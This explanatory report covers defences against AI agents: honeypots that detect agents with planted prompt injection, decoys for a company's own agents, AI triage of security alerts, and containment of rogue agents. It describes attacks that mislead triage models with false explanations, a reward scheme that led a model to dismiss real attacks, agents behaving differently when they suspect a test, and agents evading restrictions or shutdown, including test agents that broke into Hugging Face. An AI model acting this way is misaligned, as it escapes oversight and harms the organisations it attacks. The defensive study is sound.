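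In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which Reworr and Volkov thought was more typical of a person. In December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed about 16.6 million interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues reported over 21 million attempts by early 2026, with no change in the numbers of possible and confirmed agents.

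The honeypot counts attempts rather than attackers, and bots make a huge number of attempts. One address made more than 156,000. The data therefore don't show that only three in 21 million attacks come from AI agents. The 14 attempts possibly made by agents came from only seven addresses, so a few attackers may have made them all.

The tests probably missed some agents too. They counted an agent only if it obeyed the planted text, and Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, write that agents have become better at detecting and rejecting such instructions. An agent that thinks for a long time before each command would be too slow to pass the speed test. Attackers who target specific victims, such as the GTG-1002 group, had no reason to visit the decoy.

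In May 2026, before criminals and spies began using ARTEX, Mittelsteadt and colleagues took the low count to suggest that autonomous agents were not yet a significant force in real attacks, though they acknowledged most of these limits. The count is better evidence that agents were already carrying out attacks than of how common those attacks were.

### How skilled people react to decoys

Before AI agents became a concern, researchers tested decoys on professional penetration testers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from the Tularosa Study, in which 139 testers each spent a day exploring a simulated company network. The researchers excluded 16 testers, mostly because of data collection problems or late starts.

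The network had 50 real machines. For about half the testers, it also had 50 decoys that looked like real machines in a scan but never let an attack succeed. The researchers warned some of the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not this was true:

| Group | Decoys on the network | Warning about deception | Testers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 35 |
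| Warning only | No | Yes | 28 |
| Decoys only | Yes | No | 30 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 30 |

Combining decoys with a warning changed the testers' behaviour most compared with the control group. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), a later summary of this research, reported that decoys slowed and confused experienced testers. Defenders may therefore need to keep only the decoys' location secret, not their existence.

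Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite this study as showing that all 120 testers on a network with honeypots interacted extensively with the honeypots. That number can't be right, since only 60 of the study's 123 testers had decoys on their network. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding, but it makes decoys sound more thoroughly tested than they were.

### How AI agents react to decoys

Several experiments in 2026 exposed AI agents to decoys. In one, Tracebit ran ten advanced models in a live Amazon cloud environment. Tracebit reported that in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy raised an alert before the attack succeeded. This supports using decoys as an alarm, though the company chose the environment and where to put the decoys.

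Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested whether decoys can also stop an attack. Seven models started with limited access to a cloud environment and had two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain more privileges. The environment already contained ordinary decoys. Tracebit added nine kinds of trap meant to waste an agent's time or lead it away from real targets, first one by one and then all together. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the traps and in 13 of 70 with all nine.

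The effect varied a lot between models. Four of the seven never reached an objective when all the traps were present. OpenAI's Astra still reached one in eight of ten runs, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of nine. Some of the agents Tracebit counted as failures might also have succeeded without the two-hour limit. A delay of an hour helps defenders only if they use it to respond.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to trigger a stronger defence. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predicted where an attacker would probe and planned fake pages and credentials. During an attack, a simple program without AI watched each visitor. If a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, the program sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contained a fake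 secret.

An attacker using Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 applications without this defence and five with it. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, compromised 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. Roh and colleagues then tested the defence on 20 applications they had not used to design it, and ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to zero. In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX found an attack that worked only on the copy.

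Decoys weren't responsible for all of the detections, since some visitors exposed themselves by sending a recognisable attack. Each attacker in the laboratory also had a single connection, so the program could always tell which requests belonged together. Grouping requests would be harder on a public website.

Ghifiardi reached a less favourable conclusion about prevention by adding a comparison that the other experiments lacked. A small open model attacked three versions of a test service, 20 times each. When a debugging page exposed a real key, the agent stole the records every time. It never succeeded when the page was removed or when the page held a decoy key instead, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than removing the page did. However, the agent used the decoy in 19 of the 20 sessions, which revealed what it was doing.

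Removing the flaw prevented the theft, and the decoy added detection. Tracebit and Roh and colleagues left the flaws in place, so their results are compatible with this. Decoys look like a poor substitute for fixing a known flaw, but they may limit the damage from one that nobody has found or had time to fix.

Placement also matters, because decoys can be less effective beside a real weakness than in its place. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put the decoys next to a real leaked key. The agent found the key, took the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Roh and colleagues describe a similar result from AgentTrap, which put decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website and lowered the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

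### Using prompt injection against the attacker

Palisade used prompt injection to identify agents, but defenders can also use it to disrupt them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that hides instructions in decoy services to derail an attacking agent. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes defenses that exploit other weaknesses of language models, including their biases and limited memory, to hide real assets or trap agents in loops.

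Tracebit puts a short piece of text in a decoy secret, meant to trigger the safeguards that AI companies build into their models. An agent that reads the secret may then refuse to continue. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator control in 93% of runs without this text and, Tracebit reports, in none with it. The method presumably works much less well on models whose safeguards have been removed. A company's own agent might also stop working if it read the text by mistake.

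All these methods depend on the attacker's model reacting to text that its operator would want it to ignore. The Mantis paper acknowledges that attackers who know about the decoys can adapt, and that the defence will work only while prompt injection remains hard to prevent. The improvements that would protect defenders' own agents from hijacking would also protect attackers' agents from these traps.

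Some decoys also attack the attacker. In its active mode, Mantis leads the agent to compromise the machine the agent is running on. Pasquini and colleagues regard this as hacking back and do not consider it generally applicable. The machine may also belong to somebody else, as did the testing application that OpenAI's agents used as a base.

Pasquini and colleagues propose decoys that don't rely on prompt injection. In one design, a decoy service releases fake credentials only after the visitor writes a short record explaining a change. If the visitor is an agent, its writing helps identify the model. The request is a normal part of the service, so an agent trained to reject suspicious instructions has less reason to refuse.

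### Making decoys realistic

Honeypot designers have long had to choose between realism and safety. A simple honeypot that shows only a login page is cheap and fairly safe, but reveals little about the intruder. One that runs a real operating system shows everything the intruder does, but costs more and gives the intruder a real machine to misuse.

A possible compromise is to have a language model write the decoy's replies. When an intruder types a command to list the files on a server, for example, the model makes up a plausible list. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (Bridges et al., 2025), a review of such systems, describes their appeal as realistic deception with low operational risk. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of DECEIVE, an experimental honeypot from the software company Splunk, which simulates a whole Linux server without running one. Its owner can make it simulate a different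 kind of server by changing the prompt.

The model's replies must stay consistent, however. If an intruder creates a file and it is missing ten minutes later, the server will look fake. Each reply also costs money and takes time. Roh and colleagues tested adding a model to their defence to read the attacker's recent traffic and create new decoys on the isolated copy. This cost about $1.80 to $1.90 per attack but produced no significant improvement over the decoys they had already planned. Their test was too small to rule out a benefit, and the planned decoys had left little room for improvement.

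Large networks can also gain realism by imitating many ordinary systems in many places. Amazon's MadPot uses tens of thousands of sensors that look like its cloud customers' workloads, and it both collects threat data and takes defensive action automatically. A network this large could show that the same agent is visiting many supposed customers, which a single honeypot can't do (see "How do warnings reach other organisations?"). Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start testing for AI agents, because even rough figures would improve on the data from the handful of current research projects.

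### Decoys for a company's own agents

A decoy can also show when a company's own agent goes outside its scope. Suppose an agent reviews software code and has no reason to open payroll records. The company can put a fake payroll database where the agent could reach it if it went looking. If the agent logs in, an attacker may have hijacked it, an employee may have given it improper instructions, or it may have left its task without being told to. The login alert doesn't show which of these happened, so investigators still need the agent's logs.

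AI companies can do the same with their most valuable files. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoy files that look like model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that trigger an alert if anyone reads, edits or moves them. They also suggest placing decoys near computing clusters, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, because an agent trying to keep itself running outside human control would need these resources. According to Tracebit, Anthropic already uses honeypots in its security programme, and Google DeepMind has proposed them as a way to detect misaligned agents.

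Decoys for agents need more careful design than decoys for people. An employee looking for one contract will probably ignore a decoy document in the same folder, but an agent asked to summarise the folder will open everything in it. An alert triggered by opening the document would therefore mostly catch agents doing their assigned task. It is better to put a fake password in the document and trigger the alert when someone tries to use it, because an agent can summarise the document without using the password.

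### Coverage, cost and new risks

A decoy detects only the agents that touch it. A hijacked customer service agent that emails the customer list to a stranger may never leave the systems it uses every day. A decoy also can't catch an agent that only helps an attacker prepare, such as by writing malware on the attacker's own computer. So a lack of alerts doesn't show that a network is free of intruders.

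A decoy's cost depends mainly on its realism and scale. A fake password costs very little. Roh and colleagues spent a median of $2.00 to $2.40 on AI planning for each application, excluding the cost of running a second copy of the application. Mittelsteadt and colleagues put the cost of a simple ready-made honeypot for agents at a few thousand dollars, while a large company's system could cost tens of millions. Someone also has to maintain the decoys and investigate the alerts.

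Attackers can use honeypots to spread false information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a case, reported by Palo Alto Networks, in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots. Other defenders then blocked those companies. The trick worked because defenders usually assume that anything seen in a honeypot is malicious, so anyone who builds automatic blocks from honeypot data needs to check that data against other evidence.

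A badly isolated decoy can also help an intruder get further into the network, for example if it shares a password or a network connection with a real system. Such mistakes are easy to make. Ghifiardi found that a tool for monitoring the test decoys could have forwarded requests to other internal machines, and had to fix it during the study.

### Do agents that suspect a trap behave differently?

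Skilled human attackers often avoid a system once they recognise it as a honeypot. AI models seem to do this less reliably. In *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 21 models 174 samples of the information an attacker might see, such as lists of files and web traffic. The models had to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. They chose to attack the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study.

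Suspecting a trap made little difference to whether models attacked it. When models mentioned in their reasoning that something might be a trap, they still attacked one 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 showed suspicion in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, but they fell for traps at similar rates (73% and 68%).

The first of these findings may overstate how often models knowingly attack traps. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as traps and then attacked a different line, which was also a trap. The test was also artificial. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Choosing a trap by mistake had no consequences for the model, whereas an agent that did so in a real network might lose its access.

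Roh and colleagues observed something similar in a more realistic attack. Although they had told the attacking agents to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports it correctly called another item a decoy, so recognising one decoy did not always make it cautious enough to doubt the others.

Other experiments found that suspicion did change agents' behavior, often to the defender's advantage. In Tracebit's first study, telling models that there might be decoys sharply reduced how often they fully compromised the environment. In its later study, Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in two of 40 with it. Some stopped early and left real weaknesses untouched. Similarly, a warning made decoys more effective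 against human testers.

Attackers will probably get better at using suspicion selectively. Pasquini and colleagues cite a penetration-testing agent that correctly identified 19% of open-source honeypots with an ordinary prompt, and 97% when the prompt included specific clues. Tracebit has also found more capable models harder to deceive. Results from 2026 may therefore not hold for long, and defenders will have to keep testing their decoys against new models.

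A company's own agents may suspect that a decoy is part of a test by their developer. An agent could then leave the decoy alone and still misuse a real password elsewhere. The suspicion may also make an agent more reckless, like the Claude models that explained away evidence that their targets were real. None of the decoy experiments compared agents that believed they were being tested with agents that didn't, so the size of either effect is unknown. Until someone measures these effects, an untouched decoy is weak evidence that an agent stays within its limits.

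## Can AI sort the alerts quickly and safely enough?

Monitoring tools, identity checks and decoys send alerts to the SOC, but the alerts help only if somebody deals with them in time. Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of OpenAI's agents, but the alerts got too low a priority. Many security companies now sell AI systems that investigate alerts and close the ones that look harmless. These systems work much faster than people, but one that closes the wrong alert can hide an intruder from the team looking for it.

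### How many alerts go unread?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a widely repeated figure that SOCs receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% unreviewed. The numbers come from *2023 State of Threat Detection*, a survey commissioned by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Sapio Research questioned 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees in March and April 2023. The figures are therefore analysts' estimates rather than counts from logs, and they describe large organisations before AI agents were common.

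Newer surveys report different alert volumes. Vectra's next figures show a fall from 3,832 alerts a day in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, with 63% unaddressed, according to Techzine. A Ponemon Institute survey found 4,330 a day, of which teams investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). But Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts the median at about 100 a day and the mean near 1,000, because a few very large organisations raise the mean. Companies that sell AI for security teams paid for all of these surveys. The surveys are better evidence that many teams can't keep up than of how many alerts a typical team receives.

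AI agents are adding to the alert load. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed 16.9 million alerts handled by the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, but the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as unsafe use of AI and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks. The attacks were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from an organisation's own agent.

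### One alert, from arrival to decision

In one of Fishbein's cases, the AI coding tool Cursor opened a command line on a developer's computer and copied part of the machine's memory to a file. Thieves use the same technique to steal passwords, so the action set off an alert. A person or an automated system then has to work out what happened.

Sorting an alert starts with gathering context, such as who owns the computer, what the agent read beforehand and whether any data left the machine. Traditional automation runs the same searches every time. A language model with search tools can choose each search based on the last result. It might trace a copied file to see whether another program sent it elsewhere. But it can also search in the wrong place or stop too soon.

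The developer may have asked for help with a crash, an attacker may have hijacked the agent or taken over the computer, or the agent may have gone beyond its task by itself. A fixed rule only checks whether certain conditions hold, so one that treats commands from Cursor as safe will do so even when Cursor has been hijacked. A language model can work out what evidence each explanation predicts and look for it, but it may accept an innocent explanation too easily.

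With fixed rules, somebody usually sets an alert's severity in advance, and that rating may not suit new software. Fishbein found that a single detection at one customer accounted for 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. A coding agent had set it off while preparing its working environment. A language model can take the circumstances into account, including what an attacker could do with the passwords in that computer's memory.

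The last step is to dismiss the alert or escalate it to a person. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an analyst can read it to find out why. A language model may be less consistent, and its reasons are harder to check. Fishbein concluded that Cursor was probably trying to fix a fault but had still put credentials at risk, so escalating this alert would have been sensible even without an attacker. A needless escalation takes some of an analyst's time, but a wrongly dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

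### Why most alerts are false

A SOC has the same difficulty as a model provider looking for misuse: when attacks are rare, most alerts are false. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. An AI system then removes 90% of the false alerts, but also 5% of the true ones. These numbers are only illustrative:

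| | Before AI triage | After AI triage |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False alerts per day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Malicious events missed per day | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The analysts' workload falls by almost 90%, but the number of missed malicious events rises from about 37 a year to about 217. An attack usually causes more than one malicious event, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean missing the attack. But if the AI system dismisses one event for a bad reason, it may dismiss the others for the same reason.

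Whether this is a good trade depends on what the analysts would do without triage. If they could review only 109 of the original 1,010 alerts a day and chose them at random, they would see about one true alert. After triage, they would see all 9.4 that remain. Even if the system discarded 40% of the true alerts, they would still see about six.

However, real teams start with the alerts that their tools rate as most severe rather than choosing at random, and this seems to work fairly well. Williams (2026) reports in *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* that Intezer analyzed 25 million alerts and found that only about 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert rated low-severity or informational. An AI system therefore has to do better than a list sorted by severity, which is much harder than beating chance.

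The same arithmetic makes accuracy a poor measure of triage. In the example above, a system that dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. Intezer claims 98% accuracy for its AI system, according to The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), but this figure alone doesn't show what share of attacks the system misses.

### What the tests show

AI can help people investigate alerts. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used the AI product Dropzone finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy than those who worked without it. According to IT Brief UK, the study randomly assigned its 148 participants to the two groups, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey. Dropzone AI supported the project, though the Alliance's own staff analysed the data. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report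 Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reported that the test covered only escalated alerts that needed a person to confirm a malicious finding. The study therefore doesn't show how many attacks an AI system would dismiss before anyone saw them.

In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant that helps analysts detect, sort and respond to attacks. They reported that it made the security operations center more efficient and reduced analysts' workload. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI agents can, in some settings, roughly halve the number of alerts people need to review. But the test was an exercise on a simulated network, and the assistant had learned from two years of similar exercises, so an ordinary company could not expect the same improvement when it first starts using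 such an assistant.

Tests of whether AI can dismiss alerts safely have had mixed results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97.1% of alerts correctly, but the test included only 35 alerts, and GPT-5 missed one of the five real attacks.

A larger study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), found much worse performance. It replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave a model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model had to search for the evidence itself, as an analyst would. The study tested five common ways of organising the model's work, and even with the best of them, the model dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The model was GPT-4.1, which was already old by then. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two kinds of early scanning, so the results are weak evidence about later stages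 of an intrusion.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google's much newer Gemini 4 on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Gemini 4 closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 of the 39. Using a newer model evidently doesn't prevent missed attacks if the model can close any alert.

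Both models were fast enough to sort alerts. Gemini 4 took about six seconds per alert and the smaller model about one, whereas the teams in Prophet Security's survey reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. Models are still too slow and expensive to read every event, so Canale used conventional detectors to reduce about 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts before using a model. Sophos (2026), a security company, likewise advises using AI models to speed up investigations, not to replace the systems that find rare attacks among billions of events.

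Companies already use AI triage, but their data don't show how safe it is. Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts that Fishbein studied and sent 5.4% to a person. Intezer judged its own results, and no outsider has counted the attacks its system missed. In the interview study *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described a narrower use, in which a language model sorts "impossible traveller" alerts. These alerts flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

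Security operations centers (SOCs) have adopted AI faster than they have planned for it. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% have built it into a defined way of working. In Vectra AI's February 2026 survey, 76% of defenders said AI handled more than a tenth of their workload, but Vectra AI (2026) concluded that this had not yet measurably improved visibility, response speed or confidence.

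### Why models dismiss real attacks

The models in Canale's tests misjudged real evidence, but none cited an event it had not seen.

Tsegai and colleagues read the records of each investigation and found that a common mistake was treating an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place or the wrong time period. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something.

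Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones in one method, and corrected 25 but reversed 132 in another. The model usually reinterpreted what it had already read instead of looking for anything new.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that separates these jobs. One model investigates and proposes a decision. A second model, which has no access to the first one's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third decides, and it may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search has been thorough enough. Otherwise it can order another round of investigation.

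This reduced the share of missed attack alerts from 40.4% to 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The third model corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a correct one. However, the researchers tested the system on the same alerts where failures had inspired its design, so it may do less well elsewhere. The system worked almost as well with a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B. This could matter to companies that don't want to send their security data to an outside supplier, a serious concern for 61% of respondents in the Ponemon survey.

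Another remedy is to limit which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended system, ordinary software sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close others only when its reported confidence is high. The detectors found 127 attacks in three simulated runs, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model closed some alerts about real attacks, but each of the other 25 attacks still had at least one alert that stayed open. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

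The system did worse on three new runs, where the model missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision. It also detected only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had not used to tune it, compared with about 60% of all attacks in the main runs. Canale calls the simulation a best case because it records everything and links every account and device correctly.

### Text written by the attacker

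Attackers can write parts of the logs that a triage model reads, including file names, web requests and the reasons given for requesting access. They can therefore use prompt injection against the model, for instance by planting an instruction to classify their activity as harmless.

Crude instructions of this kind rarely worked in Canale's tests, causing the smaller Gemini model to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. False but plausible explanations for the activity worked better. Within eight attempts, an automated attacker that could try different explanations and see the verdicts got the smaller model to close 56% of the cases it would otherwise have kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17%, all on the first attempt, though the attacker had only four tries against it. Real attackers would seldom see the verdict directly, so these rates may be higher than defenders would face in practice.

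Telling the model to treat everything in a log as data doesn't protect it from false explanations, which can mislead it without giving it any instructions. Analysts can be fooled the same way, but they may remember a suspicious excuse they have seen before, and an attacker can't test hundreds of excuses on them unnoticed.

Limits on the model's authority helped here too. When the model could close an alert only if its confidence was high and the detectors rated the risk as moderate, the attacker's success rate fell from 56% to 30% against the smaller model and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. Against the complete system, the attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried to hide, though seven is a small sample. A SOC can also check an explanation against records the intruder can't change. For example, if a log entry mentions approved maintenance, the maintenance calendar should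 confirm it.

The triage system itself needs protection. It often has access to logs, internal databases and other security tools, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these connections as well as the model. A hijacked system would do less harm if it could only read logs and recommend a decision than if it could also change settings.

### Explanations that mislead analysts

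Most commercial systems explain their decisions in ordinary language. A model also writes these explanations, so they may not match how the system reached its decisions. Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, found that badly designed explanations can add to analysts' mental workload, give them misplaced confidence or lead them to worse decisions.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, warns that analysts may trust a system too much or too little if it closes alerts without giving reasons. Analysts who trust it too little will repeat its work, which removes most of the benefit.

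*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of an explanation affected analysts' accuracy, workload and trust. It recommends aiming for the right amount of trust rather than as much as possible. For experienced analysts, it suggests explanations they can test, such as what would have changed the system's decision.

Links to the underlying log entries also help because analysts can judge the evidence for themselves, but the system may link to the wrong entries. When Canale's models examined real attacks, only 56–68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack.

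### Rewards for closing alerts

Managers buy triage systems to reduce the number of alerts, so they may judge them by that number. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an AI system might pursue such a target at the expense of finding attacks. Human teams face a similar temptation, as 60% of analysts in Vectra's 2023 survey said their organisation judged its SOC partly by the number of tickets it dealt with.

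Canale ran into this problem while training a small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The main part of the reward worked as follows:

| Decision | If the alert is false | If the alert is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to an analyst | 0 | +0.5 |

With these scores, a model that maximized its average score would close an alert that had a one-in-three chance of being a real attack, even though it loses a point whenever it closes one. If an alert has a probability *p* of being real, closing it scores an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, while sending it to an analyst scores an average of 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4.

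Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards it wrongly closed 43% to 86%, depending on the training run. Canale thinks the reward is a likely cause but could not prove it. A five-fold penalty for closing an attack didn't reliably fix the problem. More training on correctly labelled examples reduced the error rate to 13%.

A company that tested only familiar attacks could easily have missed this, because reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% when the training examples included every type of attack in the test.

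Setting a strict limit on missed attacks is safer than weighing them against other goals. *REFINE* (2026), a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, must catch every high-risk alert in its tuning data before it may close more of the harmless ones. On alerts from a real industrial SOC, it was the only method tested that met this condition in all four scenarios. But this result is for the data used to tune the system, so it doesn't guarantee that *REFINE* will catch every new attack.

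### Checking dismissals and granting autonomy in stages

When the AI system wrongly dismisses an alert, the mistake tends to stay hidden because nobody investigates closed alerts. The Hacker News similarly argues that when teams never read low-severity alerts, the missed threats don't surface, so nobody corrects the rules that missed them. Analysts could catch some of these mistakes by auditing a sample of the alerts the AI system has dismissed.

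Rechecking a small random sample of the dismissed alerts will catch very few mistakes. In the illustrative company above, the AI system dismisses about 900 false alerts a day and about one true alert every two days. An analyst who rechecked 50 dismissed alerts a day, picked at random, would find a true one about once every five weeks. That is too slow to stop an attack, and a good estimate of the error rate would take years.

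Audits can find more mistakes if they focus on risky dismissals. Across the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 211 of the 602 wrongly dismissed attack alerts came from investigations in which every search returned nothing. A SOC that rechecked all such dismissals would have caught about a third of the mistakes. A SOC can also run simulated attacks and count how many the system dismisses. This gives a much quicker estimate because the team already knows the right answers, as long as the simulations include attack methods the system has not seen before.

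The results can help a SOC decide how much the system should do alone. Mohsin and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and match each to the trust a task requires. In their exercise, analysts began by reviewing every output and approving all critical actions, and let the assistant handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable. This is a sensible way to introduce such a system, but one simulated exercise doesn't establish how long each stage should last.

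Canale's results suggest that the stages should not be too short. The system lost none of 25 attacks in one run but did worse in the next three, so a SOC that promoted it after the first run would have acted too early. A team could start with a narrow type of alert that is easy to verify, such as impossible travel, and return to closer supervision whenever it changes the model or the detection rules. Factories and water utilities have reason to go even more slowly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that the same alarm there can mean an attack, a broken machine or normal variation, and that a mistake can have physical consequences. Letting the system take actions, such as disconnecting a machine, requires further safeguards (see "How is an agent stopped, and when is it safe to restart it?").

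Cost will push companies towards autonomy sooner. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated the economics of language models in SOCs and found most arrangements unprofitable, partly because people spend time checking the output and redoing work the model gets wrong. For the most accurate models, under favourable assumptions, full autonomy raised the up-front investment a SOC could justify from about 10% of its normal operating costs to 80–90%. But the simulation assumes that the final work is as good as a human team's, so it leaves out the cost of a breach that follows a wrongly dismissed alert, which is the main reason to keep people checking.

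## How is an agent stopped, and when is it safe to restart it?

Once a SOC decides an alert is real, someone has to stop the agent. Stronger containment steps interrupt more legitimate work, and even a full shutdown can leave behind stolen keys, scheduled jobs or planted instructions, so a stopped agent is not necessarily safe to restart.

### Containment steps, from mildest to most severe

Consider again the customer service agent that received an email asking it to send out the full customer list. Its owner has six main options:

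| Step | What it leaves running | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for risky actions | Everything that doesn't need approval, such as reading more email | Replies wait until a person has checked them |
| Remove a tool, such as sending email | The agent, its other tools and its access to customer records | All replies, including those to genuine customers |
| End the session | Stored memory, queued tasks and the agent's other sessions | The conversation in progress and any half-finished job |
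| Revoke credentials | Programs on the agent's own machine, and sometimes sessions that are already open | Every job that uses the same keys, including other agents' |
| Cut network access | Programs on the isolated machine, which can still change or delete its files | Everything the machine does for other systems |
| Shut down the agent and its sub-agents | Copies nobody knows about, and anyone who has stolen the agent's keys | All the agent's work, and any process that depends on it |

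The order is only approximate, since revoking a shared key may cause more disruption than shutting down one agent.

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer sees enough to judge the action. A request to "send email" looks routine if it doesn't show that 8,412 customer records are going to an outside address. Removing a tool can fail when another tool does the same job. An agent that has lost its email tool may still be able to send the records by running commands.

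Revoking credentials can fail to stop an agent because many applications check a password only once, then issue a session token that may keep working after an administrator disables the account. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, therefore advises finding out who can end open sessions, cancel tokens and disable the accounts that software uses. It suggests logging in with a practice account, disabling it, and checking that the open session ends while other users can carry on.

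Cutting network access preserves the contents of the machine's working memory, which a shutdown would erase. These may include keys or programs that never appeared in a log.

A shutdown has to include the agent's sub-agents. If the owner stops only the parent agent, its sub-agents may finish their tasks or start agents of their own. It is safer to block the creation of new agents first and then use the delegation chain to find those already running. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise operators to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its model's weights or run a model unmonitored, since a copy outside the operator's control would survive the shutdown.

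### How the choice depends on who directs the agent

The victim of an *attacker-run agent* can't remove the agent's tools or end its session with the model. The victim can revoke the accounts the agent has stolen and block its connections, but the agent keeps running elsewhere and can look for another way in. For example, Hugging Face could cut off the agents that broke into its network, but only OpenAI could stop them. A model provider can close the attacker's account, which stops the agent until the attacker finds another model but doesn't remove any malware the agent has installed.

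The owner of a *hijacked agent* can use all six steps, and a mild one may be enough if the owner notices early. Ending the session isn't enough on its own, because the malicious email is still in the inbox and could hijack the next session. The owner should first move the email somewhere the agent can't read it. If a thief has copied the agent's key, the thief can still use it after the agent is shut down, so the owner has to revoke the key.

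In a *control incident* the operator also has every option, but the agent may look for a way around a partial restriction because it is still pursuing its task. Limits that the agent can't change, such as a network block on separate equipment, are safer than new instructions. The operator should also consider pausing other runs of the same model. Before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in, agents in other test runs were attacking OpenAI's internal systems.

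If defenders don't yet know which kind of incident they have, they can start by revoking the accounts involved and isolating the affected machines, which helps in all three cases.

### The October 2026 practices

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA may apply to companies that deploy agents as well as those that train or test them. The first two cover preparation, much of which determines what an operator can do later.

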